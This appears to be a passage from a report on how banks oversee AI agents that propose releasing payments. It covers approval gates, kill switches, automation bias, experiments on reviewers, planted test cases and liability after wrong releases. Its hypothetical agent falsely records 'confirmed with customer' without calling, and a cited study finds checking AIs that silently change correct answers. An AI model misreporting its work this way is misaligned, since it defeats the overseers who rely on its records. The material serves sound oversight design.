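British law, by contrast, has given banks more time. Since October 2024, a bank that has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can delay a sterling payment within the United Kingdom until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. The previous limit was the end of the next business day. If a suspicious order arrives on Monday, the bank must establish its grounds by the end of Tuesday and can then hold the payment until the end of Friday while it contacts the customer or the police.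 It must tell the customer about the delay unless the law forbids this, and it is liable for any interest or charges that the delay causes.

This power is useful for a person reviewing an agent's fraud case, but it applies only when someone other than the payer is suspected of fraud or dishonesty. A backlog of reviews or an agent's uncertainty alone is not enough to use it.

When nobody can review a payment in time, people can still control three things.

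Banks can set limits in advance, and these might be lower for instant payments than for other payments. If the gate refuses an instant payment, the bank can offer the customer a slower transfer that leaves time for a review. EU banks must also let customers set their own maximum for instant payments, either per payment or per day.

Banks can decide what happens when nobody responds to an approval request. Some workflow software can approve a request automatically after a set time. For payments, the money should stay where it is until someone responds. If the law or the payment system doesn't allow the bank to hold a payment, the approval gate should refuse it. With automatic approval, an attacker could get a payment approved by flooding the queue with requests and waiting.

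People can also stop the flow of payments. The FSB lists a "kill switch" as a form of human oversight, with options ranging from complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation. In a payment system, the switch should act on the gate rather than the agent. One person should be able to use it on suspicion alone, but restarting should require two people. The bank must also plan for the reviewers' workload afterwards, since a gradual return to human operation could send a day's worth of payments to ten reviewers.

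Staff need time to notice a problem and stop the gate, so the bank also needs a limit on how much the gate can release without a person's approval. Suppose the gate releases 40 payments a minute of up to $5,000 each, and staff take 15 minutes to notice a problem and press the switch. The bank could send 600 wrong payments in that time, worth up to $3 million. A limit of $200,000 in any hour would cap the loss in those 15 minutes at $200,000.

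### Should a person approve every payment?

In October 2026, several large American banks spoke publicly about restricting AI agents. Bank of America indicated in a CNBC interview that a person should still approve money leaving an account (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Citigroup doesn't allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there. JPMorgan Chase warned of "rogue agents" and will keep outside agents out until it has built tools to protect its customers. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), the broker Charles Schwab has the same policy and was blocking Meta's assistant Muse dozens of times a week.

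All of these restrictions apply to customers' own agents. When Bank of America wants a person to approve the payment, that person is presumably the customer, who knows whether they meant to pay. An employee who reviews a stopped payment has to decide something else. The banks also have a commercial reason to be strict. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. If customers' agents looked for better rates and the three banks had to pay 3% on that money, it would cost them $47 billion a year.

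Their other reason, uncertainty about liability, also applies inside a bank. Bank of America says it will keep its restriction while it works out who is liable for a payment an AI has authorized. A bank whose own agent releases the wrong payment can't blame a customer's software, so it has at least as much reason to want a named person responsible for the release.

Others think that human approval of each action can't keep up with AI agents. Firms at the Bank of England's roundtables on AI made this argument. The designers of SAFR, Singapore's framework, applied the same reasoning, so only one of its four outcomes requires waiting for a person. The FSB wrote in its June draft that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions becomes impractical as the use of agents grows, since an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and can go wrong at any of them. It suggested that other AI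 systems might have to do some of the monitoring.

For agents that carry out financial transactions, the Financial Stability Board's draft lists human approval or dual authorization above a certain value, and restrictions on direct access to payment systems so that a person has to execute the payment. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* goes further than the draft when it interprets it to mean that decision-by-decision review does not scale. Approving one payment is much less work than watching the hundreds of steps that lead to it.

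There is little evidence that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together securities regulators, belongs on this side of the argument, though it is often cited there. According to The Asian Banker, IOSCO reported in May 2026 that some of its members are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI. Experimenting with this kind of monitoring is compatible with having a person approve every large payment.

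The FSB moved closer to the banks' position in its final version, which came out the day after Bank of America's interview. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported that the board now wanted more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. The board also dropped a suggestion that banks treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents don't reason like humans. It introduced a principle of "least agency", which is least privilege applied to agents, as 葉 reported in *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (2026). DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary and adaptable to a firm's size and risks.

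One of the FSB's case studies combines the two positions. A large international bank has an agent that looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to detect them. Fraud analysts review and approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. It also contributed to a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period in 2025.

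Nobody at this bank could approve each transaction, because its systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day, but there are few enough rules for people to read. Analysts can also test a proposed rule on last month's transactions to see what it would have stopped, which they can't do with a single payment. However, wrongly approving a rule affects every payment it covers, rather than just one. These rules detect fraud, and a rule that releases held payments would need stricter testing because a mistake would send money out. The FSB doesn't report how many proposals the analysts rejected, or how much of the fall in losses came from the agent and how much from the older systems around it.

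Bank of America and the FSB agree on more than their public statements suggest. Both would have a person approve Calder's $250,000, and neither expects a person to follow every search an agent makes. They differ over small, routine payments. Bank of America's principle, as reported, sets no minimum amount for human approval, while the FSB would let a bank choose one. For payments below that minimum, the question is whether it is enough for a person to have approved the rule and its limits.

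Limits set beforehand are the only practical option for instant payments. For ordinary exceptions, the claim that reviewers cannot keep up is mainly an argument about cost, because 29 reviewers could handle the invented bank's whole queue at six minutes per exception. Whether they would be worth their salaries depends on d, which every example here has assumed. If approvers with a full queue catch few wrong proposals, a bank gains little by sending them more proposals.

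## Whether the approver catches the error

An approval protects a bank only if the approver notices when something is wrong. Two mistakes at Citigroup, neither involving AI, show how several people in a row can approve a payment that none of them would knowingly have sent. Experiments on people who review AI proposals give some idea of how well approvers might catch errors when an agent prepares the case.

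### Three approvals at Citibank in 2020

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On August 11, 2020, it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it sent almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the appeal ruling in the lawsuit that followed, describes these events.

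Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, and Revlon had decided to pay all the lenders their interest to date. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to divert the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account" inside the bank. If they didn't, Flexcube would wire it to the lenders along with the interest.

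Staff had to enter the wash account in three boxes on the screen, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". The maker entered it only in the last. In the screenshot that the law firm Lowenstein reproduces, the user seems clearly to be sending the principal to an internal account.

Citibank required three people to approve such a payment, which it called "six-eye" approval. The maker and checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, and the final approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that filling in the "principal" box was enough, so neither the checker nor the approver caught the mistake. Flexcube then warned the checker that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show how much. Because the interest was supposed to leave, he clicked "yes". A warning that showed the amount might well have stopped him.

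Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the principal back. Some lenders returned about $385 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others kept more than $500 million. They had a strong reason to keep it, because Revlon was thought to be deeply insolvent and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

In February 2021, a trial judge let the lenders keep the money under New York's "discharge for value" rule, which can protect a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a genuine debt. The appeals court vacated that judgment in September 2022, after Citibank had spent two years in court over a mistake that one of its approvers could have stopped. The court held that the rule didn't apply because the loan was not due for another three years and the lenders had notice of the mistake. American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case* gives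 the amount at stake as $504 million.

### A stopped payment of $280

Citigroup's second mistake began with a payment exception. In March 2024, its sanctions screening stopped four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Staff quickly cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in the system. According to Arise TV's *Citigroup Mistakenly Transfers $81 Trillion Instead of $280 to Client*, which retells a Financial Times investigation, the technology team then told a payments employee to enter the transactions by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't.

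In April, the bank mistakenly credited the customer's account with $81 trillion. The employee who entered the payment missed the error, and so did a second person whose job was to check it. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and found the error 90 minutes after the bank posted it. The bank took several more hours to reverse the entry.

No money left the bank. According to *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), Citigroup said that a payment of this size could not have gone out and that other controls would have stopped it. Citigroup had nine other near misses of at least $1 billion in the year of the error, and 13 the year before. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so outsiders can't compare Citigroup's record with those of other banks, but several former regulators and risk managers told the Financial Times that near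 misses this large are unusual.

A person whose only task was to check the payment approved it, even though the amount was more than 500 times Citigroup's market value. Another employee found the error while looking at balances, where the extra zeros had produced an absurd total. Ordinary software could also have caught it by comparing the re-entered amount with the original $280.

### Rare errors and automation bias

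An AI agent gives approvers a further reason to check less carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of omission, when people overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice. An approver of the Calder payment who never asked who owns Adrion Holdings, because the agent's summary left it out, would make an error of omission. An approver who knew that the supplier had changed hands but still accepted "false hit, release" would make an error of commission.

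The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

The bias is hard to avoid when the agent is accurate, because trusting it is nearly always right. At the invented bank's error rate of 0.5%, 50 of an agent's 10,000 proposals are wrong. An approver who reviews 70 cases a day sees a wrong one about every three days, and careful checking in between finds no errors. If the approver catches 60% of the 50 wrong proposals, the bank still makes 20 bad payments.

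When errors are rare, even a good approver can also look difficult. Suppose the same approver mistakenly refuses 2% of the 9,950 sound proposals, or 199 of them. Adding the 30 bad proposals the approver catches makes 229 refusals, of which only 13% are right. Colleagues will remember the mistaken refusals, and the approver may start to refuse less often.

### When two checkers miss the same error

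A bank might add a second checker. Let m be the chance that one checker misses a wrong proposal. If two checkers make their mistakes independently, the chance that both miss it is m × m, or m². But some errors are harder to see than others, and the checkers may share a mistaken belief, as at Citibank. The correlation between their misses, r, is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The chance that both miss is

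m² + r·m(1 − m)

The second term is the extra risk from missing the same errors. At r = 1, the two terms add up to m, so the second checker adds nothing. The table shows the results for the 50 bad proposals above, rounded to whole payments.

| Correlation r | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Bad payments released | Both miss, if each misses 40% | Bad payments released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2 | 16% | 8 |
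| 0.3 | 8.8% | 4 | 23.2% | 12 |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 7 | 30.4% | 15 |
| 1 | 20% | 10 | 40% | 20 |

A bank that assumed the two checkers miss errors independently would expect two bad payments in the second column but might get seven. With m at 20% and r at 0.6, a checker whose colleague has missed an error has a 68% chance of missing it too.

Several common arrangements raise r. If both checkers read the agent's summary, a fact it omits is missing for both. If they use the same screen, they may misread it in the same way. A checker who knows that a competent colleague has already approved the payment may also look less closely. A second AI built on a similar model may misread a document as the first one did, so the two will appear to agree.

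The bank can lower r by giving the two checkers different things to examine. For the Calder payment, one could investigate who owns the supplier while the other compares the payment with the invoice and the customer's account. Hiding the first checker's decision from the second would also help, since the second could not rely on it.

### What reviewers caught in experiments

No published experiment seems to have bank staff approve an AI agent's payment proposals. The most similar task is probably in the courts, where people also read a file of documents and decide whether a claim for money meets the rules. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in which the defendant never responds. At the Los Angeles court they worked with, staff attorneys spend about four minutes on a case. The court granted all 92 requests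 in one random sample, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

The researchers then gave 66 law students up to ten minutes per case and a checklist. Half of the reviews came with an AI's recommendation on each legal requirement and supporting quotations from the file. Students with the AI were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students without the AI got right.

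The AI's effect differed by type of defect. When a company had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, students with the AI caught 17 of 18 cases, compared with 11 of 18 without it. That check is similar to comparing Calder's payment with its invoice. When the documents didn't prove who had owned the debt, both groups caught only three of six. These numbers are small, but ownership is also the hard part of the Calder case.

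The type of error mattered even more in a larger experiment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions reports. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to spot. An approver might likewise notice a wrong digit in an account number but miss that OFAC's 50 Percent Rule applies to an unlisted company.

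Reviewers may also not know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks, much as a wrong payment can pass a policy gate. The participants had been warned that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

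Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In a bank, knowledge of sanctions and payments may therefore matter more than familiarity with the agent.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure. When one correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

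A test by Anthropic suggests that approvers also get worse as requests accumulate. According to the software blog Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands that a coding agent asked to run, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* adds that users approve 97% of requests to run commands in normal use. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to read a longer proposal that needs a real decision. Anthropic used the test to justify replacing most command approvals with an automatic check, so it had a reason to want people to do badly. People who approve commands in the middle of their own work may also be less careful than staff whose whole job is to approve payments.

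Professionals often do better than online volunteers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's advice. They gave up a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias in 3.9% of decisions by West Point cadets and 9.0% of those by the general public. These percentages count only cases where people changed their minds, so they leave out errors that people missed from the start. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of the bias when experts did a task from their real work.

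Bank approvers are professionals doing their own job, which is a reason for optimism. But errors in these experiments were far more common than one in 200. Four of the seven proposals that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, and a third of the programming tasks had hidden defects. Participants also knew that researchers were studying them. A bank could have better reviewers than any of these studies and still catch a smaller share of errors, so it has to measure its own catch rate.

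### An AI as the second checker

Because people tire, a bank may want another AI to check their approvals. In Anthropic's test, an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did as well late in a session as early on. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared investment advice from AI models and from people. Before anyone applied pressure, people endorsed 13.3% of the high-risk fraudulent investments, while the models endorsed almost none. But these scams contained warning signs in the text, and a well-forged ownership document might contain none.

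An experiment closer to banking was less encouraging. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave an AI agent the simulated mobile payments that a conventional fraud model was uncertain about. The agent could look up the transaction, the model's score and the reasons for it, related accounts, and similar past cases. On a sample that was half fraud, the agent was right in 65.0% of cases, compared with 71.7% for the fraud model alone. When the two disagreed, the agent was usually wrong, but it gave a coherent explanation every time. An approver who simply preferred the better explanation would often choose the wrong decision.

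A second AI can also defer to the first. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), agents answered a question about a medical image and then received a false finding. Some changed a correct answer, and their written reasoning didn't disclose the change. The checking AI should therefore work from the original documents without seeing the first agent's conclusion. *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI* warns that language models used as verifiers judge whether an output seems reasonable, so well-worded errors get past them.

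The safest time to use the second AI is after the person has decided. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), researchers used language models this way when choosing studies for a literature review, and the models flagged some studies that people had wrongly excluded. In a bank, the AI could send an approved payment back for another look, and a mistaken objection would waste only a few minutes.

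### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Showing the documents before the proposal.** The approver reads the payment and its main documents, records a provisional decision, and only then sees what the agent proposes. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of security alerts, reports from earlier research that such delays can reduce over-reliance on AI but can also make experienced analysts too ready to dismiss good advice. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* judged first, yet after seeing the AI's advice they still gave up 38 correct answers, while correcting 29 wrong ones. Recording the provisional decision does at least let the bank study how approvers change their decisions after seeing the proposal.

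Better displays save time more reliably than they prevent mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and linked each one to the agent's evidence. The 12 participants found errors about 40 seconds faster, but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, too little to mean much with so few people. They were also more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 on the old screen. The researchers suspect the green check marks beside each requirement contributed. More AI commentary is no substitute for documents either. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding a language model's analysis didn't significantly change accuracy or over-reliance.

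Requiring a reason can backfire if only refusals need one. In the emissions experiment, some workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They accepted more wrong figures than workers who could just click "incorrect", but they also rejected fewer correct ones and were slightly more accurate overall. A bank that fears wrong releases more than delays should make approving at least as much work as refusing. For example, it could require approvers to name the document that rules out a sanctions match. Beck and colleagues tested extra work only for rejections, so their experiment provides no direct evidence that requiring a reason for approvals would help.

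**Planted test cases** are proposals that the bank knows to be wrong and puts into the normal queue to count how many the approvers catch. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Staff might alter the register extract in a copy of an old case to show a sanctioned person as the supplier's owner, then let the agent prepare the file as usual. If they edited the agent's summary instead, approvers might learn to recognise the edits. They could also respell listed names, as Huyut did to test models. The gate must block every planted case, whatever the approver decides.

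The main benefit of planting cases with known errors is that the bank can measure how often approvers catch them. If approvers catch 60 of 100 planted cases, the bank can be about 95% sure that the true rate for such cases is between 50% and 70%. The same catch rate from 20 cases would give a range of roughly 40% to 80%. If one case in every 50 is planted, an approver who reviews 70 cases a day would take about 14 weeks to see 100 planted cases, while a team of ten would take less than two weeks.

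A bank can estimate r in the same way by giving the same planted cases to two checkers who can't see each other's answers. If each checker misses 20 of 100 cases, including 14 that both miss, r is (0.14 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or about 0.6.

Planted cases may also keep approvers alert. In the programming study, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the increase. If the effect of a visible failure fades after a single correct task, planted cases would have to be frequent to work as reminders. The bank should tell staff that it plants cases, and use the results to fix the process rather than to punish approvers, who may otherwise refuse everything doubtful.

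The falling catch rate in Anthropic's test is the best numerical evidence for limiting the approver's workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument by comparing a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred. But fewer requests won't help if nobody can understand them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval request didn't contain enough information.

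More time per case might also help. Time pressure did not make the medical experts follow wrong advice more often, but when they followed it, their mistakes were larger under time pressure. The bank's staffing plan therefore has to include a limit on how many cases one person may approve in a session and a queue for the rest.

Rotating approvers between queues has the weakest support, because none of these experiments tested it. It could interrupt the habit of approving and break up pairs who trust each other too much. But it could also put someone who knows little about sanctions in charge of a sanctions case, and the programming study suggests that knowledge matters a lot. A sensible compromise is to rotate people only among the kinds of exceptions they know well.

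**Authority to refuse without penalty** has not been tested directly either, but there is a good case for it. When errors are rare, even a competent approver may make seven unnecessary refusals for every necessary one, and a manager who treats those seven as mistakes teaches the approver to say yes. The bank can instead treat a refusal as a request for more evidence and let only someone outside the business line overrule it. It should also exclude refusals from any speed target.

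### Why approval rates and review times mislead

Managers often look first at how many proposals their staff approve, since the system records this automatically. These invented approvers each review the same 10,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong:

| Approver | Approval rate | Bad payments released |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 50 |
| Catches 60% of errors and refuses nothing else | 99.7% | 20 |
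| Catches every error and refuses nothing else | 99.5% | 0 |
| Refuses 2% of proposals at random | 98% | 49 |

The approval rates of the best and worst approvers differ by half a percentage point. The approver with the lowest rate looks the most critical but catches only one bad payment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the general point that agreeing with an AI shows good judgment only if people can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice. To find out whether its approvers can do this, the bank has to know which proposals were wrong.

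Review time is only a slightly better indicator of whether the approver caught the error. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time spent and accuracy, and workers spent about as long on answers they got wrong as on those they got right. In the programming study, people spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time probably went to fixing the defect after they found it.

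A two-second approval of the Calder payment would be alarming because nobody can read the file that fast, but a ten-minute approval is only weak evidence that the approver read it, since they may have been on the phone. If the bank disabled the "approve" button for three minutes to prevent fast approvals, every review would last at least three minutes, whether or not approvers read more of the file.

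Records of which documents the approver opened are more useful, as are later checks of a random sample of approved payments. Planted cases remain the most direct measure, and would also suit a bank that follows Singapore's call to audit human oversight. The bank can replace the assumed 60% in the review formula with the resulting catch rate. It should use a separate rate for each kind of exception, because approvers who catch 80% of wrong account numbers may catch only 30% of hidden owners.

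## What a bank can do after a wrong release

Even approvers who catch 80% of wrong account numbers miss one in five. The bank then has to try to get the money back, work out who bears the loss and find out why it released the payment. Recovery is the most urgent, because a thief can empty the receiving account within minutes.

### Asking for the money back

Suppose Calder's bank sends the $250,000 to the wrong account in Croatia, through an intermediary bank in New York. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial rules that every state has adopted, governs wire transfers. It treats each step in the chain as a separate payment order from one bank to the next. Under the rule in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), the sender's power to cancel shrinks as the payment moves along:

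- Until the next bank accepts the order, the sender can cancel it, as long as the notice arrives in time for that bank to act.
- Once an intermediary has accepted the order, it has to agree to the cancellation, unless the payment system's rules allow one without its consent. It must also cancel the order it sent onward.
- Once the recipient's bank has accepted, the same consent is necessary, and the sender also needs a specific ground. The payment must have been unauthorized, a duplicate, too large, or addressed to someone with no right to it.

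A wrong account number is a valid ground, but it doesn't force the recipient's bank to agree. If that bank agrees, it can take the money back from its customer only as far as the general law on returning money received by mistake (the law of mistake and restitution) allows. The sender normally has to cover the other bank's losses and legal fees, even if the attempt fails. For the last step of this payment, European law would probably apply instead.

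What a recall can achieve also depends on the type of payment:

| Type of payment | What the sending bank can do | What can still prevent recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Between two accounts at the same bank | Reverse the entry, if the account terms allow it | The recipient has withdrawn the money |
| Fedwire | Ask the receiving bank to return the money | The receiving bank or its customer refuses |
| ACH credit | Send a reversal within five banking days of settlement for errors such as a duplicate or wrong amount | The account no longer holds enough money |
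| Ordinary euro transfer | Send a recall through the payee's bank | The payee refuses |
| Instant euro transfer | Send a recall through the payee's bank | The payee refuses, or moved the money seconds after it arrived |

Staff should phone the other bank as well as message it, and ask it to hold whatever is left in the account. If the account holder refuses to return the money and the bank has no right to take it, only a court can order repayment. An honest recipient may also refuse, as some of Revlon's lenders did.

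### When the bank departs from the customer's order

The customer doesn't have to wait for any of this. Under the New York State Senate's *Erroneous Execution of Payment Order* (2014), a bank that pays too much, pays twice or pays the wrong person can't charge the customer for its mistake. For Calder's order to pay Voskan Marine $250,000, the results would be:

| What the bank sends | What Calder owes the bank | What the bank must try to recover |
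|---|---|---|
| $2,500,000 to Voskan Marine | $250,000 | $2,250,000 |
| $250,000 to Voskan Marine, twice | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| $250,000 to a stranger's account | Nothing | $250,000 |
| $235,000 to Voskan Marine | $235,000, or $250,000 if the bank sends the rest | Nothing |

The rule makes no exception for mistakes by software, so the bank bears the loss whether an employee or an agent entered the wrong account number.

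Under the official comments on Article 4A, reprinted in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995), a recipient can sometimes keep an overpayment. Suppose Calder owes its supplier, Voskan Marine, $500,000 and orders its bank to pay half, but the bank pays that amount twice. If Voskan accepts the second payment in good faith as settlement of the debt, a court may let it keep the money. The bank then takes over Voskan's claim against Calder for that $250,000, so it may recover the money from its own customer, who hadn't planned to pay it yet.

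Calder must take reasonable care to spot the error and report it within 90 days of hearing from the bank about the payment. If it doesn't, it loses some interest on its refund but not the refund itself.

### When the bank sends exactly what the customer ordered

In many wrong releases from exception review, the bank carries out the customer's order correctly, so the rule on erroneous execution doesn't protect the customer. For example, a bank that clears a fraud hold too easily may send the right amount to the account the customer named, but that account belongs to a thief.

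The customer usually bears the loss from its own typing errors too. The New York State Senate's *Erroneous Payment Orders* (2014) makes an exception if the bank and customer had agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. The bank then bears the loss if the customer followed the procedure and can prove that the bank would have caught the error had it done the same.

Suppose Calder's contract requires the bank to phone Calder before paying any new account number. Calder mistypes Voskan Marine's account number. The agent writes "confirmed with customer" although nobody has called, and the approver releases the payment. Calder has a good case that the bank should bear the loss. According to a comment in the South Carolina Senate journal, a bank is responsible when its employees skip steps in such a procedure. The bank could hardly avoid that responsibility by assigning the phone call to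 an agent.

The contract matters because the New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* defines a security procedure as one that the customer and bank have agreed on. A bank's internal policy gate and approval rules don't qualify by themselves. But if the bank promises customers that a person will check every payment above $5,000 for errors, customers may be able to rely on that promise in court.

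A customer can be bound by a payment order they never authorized, such as one from a thief with stolen login details. The New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2026) makes such an order binding if the agreed procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank can prove that it followed the procedure in good faith. The bank must also have obeyed any recorded restrictions from the customer, such as a list of permitted payees, so it should put these restrictions in the gate, where an agent can't overlook them. The New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders* still lets the customer avoid the loss in some cases, for instance by proving that the thief got the access details from a source outside the customer's control.

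None of these rules helps with a payment to a sanctioned person, because recovering the money doesn't undo the breach, and the bank may have to block any funds that are returned.

### Defective execution in Europe

European law divides the loss in a similar way. Suppose Voskan Marine tells its Croatian bank to pay €40,000 to a supplier in Vienna, and the bank's agent replaces the account number with one from an old invoice. The liability rule in the second Payment Services Directive, which the European Banking Authority reproduces as *Article 89*, makes the payer's bank responsible for executing the payment correctly. If the bank is liable, it must refund the payment without undue delay and restore the account to the state it would have been in without the defective payment. It also owes any interest and charges that the mistake caused. Even if it isn't liable, the bank must try to trace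 the payment free of charge when the customer asks.

If Voskan Marine gave the wrong account number itself, the bank isn't liable. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015) still requires the bank to make reasonable efforts to recover the money, and the payee's bank to cooperate. If they can't recover it, the payer's bank must give Voskan Marine the information it needs to sue. A bank therefore has to be able to prove who supplied the account number, which it may be unable to do if its records show only the repaired number.

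A new Payment Services Regulation would keep these rules but require an immediate refund when the payer's bank is liable. The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) would also let the payee's bank return the money instead of crediting the payee if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud, and would require it to do so if the evidence is "clear and incontrovertible". An unusual payment would not be enough by itself. For instant transfers, the payee's bank would have ten seconds to give notice of the return, so software would have to make the decision.

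The Council adopted its position on October 29, but Berryman (2026) noted a few days later in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that Parliament still had to vote. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox. Those provisions would therefore apply in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

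### When a customer's own agent made the payment

A customer may also regret a payment that their own AI agent made. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight. The ticket meets every condition the user set, but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user may well say that they never authorized such a useless ticket.

Goodwin considers US law on liability between customer and bank largely settled. A customer who gives an agent their login details is responsible for what it does, unless the customer told the bank that the agent's permission had ended or the bank broke its own security procedures. It is still unclear whether the customer can recover the loss from the company that provided the agent. That depends on what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

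Who pays is less clear in Britain and the EU. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) finds no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds the customer's spending limit. The law firm suggests that British regulators might borrow from their rules for customers who are tricked into making a payment. Under those rules, the sending bank must usually reimburse the consumer, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank covers half. But an agent's bad flight booking is not fraud, so the comparison may not hold.

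A bank whose own agent changes an account number can't rely on this uncertainty, because its customer gave a correct order and never chose the agent. The bank may have a contract claim against the software vendor, but it has to refund the customer whether or not that claim succeeds.

### The release record

To settle these questions, the bank needs a record of how the payment came to be released. Different systems should write different parts of the record, so that the agent can't edit the account of its own work. Like SAFR's audit log, the record should show any later alteration.

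| Part of the record | What it contains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The original order, any repairs, and the payment digest at approval and at release | Payment system and policy gate |
| Evidence | A copy of each record the agent opened, with its source and time | Logs of the systems that hold the records |
| Agent | Model version, prompt version, available tools and full output | Software that runs the agent |
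| Rules | The version of each rule, its result and the sanctions list in use | Policy gate |
| Approver's view | An exact copy of the screen, and the documents the approver opened | Approval software |
| Identity | Who approved, on which device and with which entitlement | Entitlement system |
| Time | When the agent proposed the release, the person approved it and the money left | All systems, set to the same clock |
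| Reason | The approver's own reason, written before the release | The approver |

The record should contain copies of the evidence rather than links to it, because a company register may show a different owner by the time anyone investigates. The bank may also be unable to rerun the case if the provider has withdrawn the version of the model that the agent used.

Suppose Calder's $250,000 has gone to a thief's account. If the two digests match, nobody changed the payment after approval. If the repair history shows that an analyst replaced the account number that morning, the bank probably owes Calder a refund. If the copy of the screen doesn't show the change, the approver had little chance of noticing it, and the bank should fix the screen before it blames the approver. If the screen did show the change, the approver missed it, and the bank can use planted cases to check whether other approvers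 miss such changes too.

Goodwin wants companies that provide payment agents to keep records of what the customer reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions, because a checked box isn't enough. A bank should keep records at least as detailed of its own approvals, especially where the law requires it to prove that it followed an agreed procedure.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

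If an investigator asks the agent why it recommended release, the model will generate a fluent new answer from the question and the case file. That answer isn't a record of how the model reached its recommendation. If the provider has updated the model since then, the answer comes from a different model than the one that made the recommendation.

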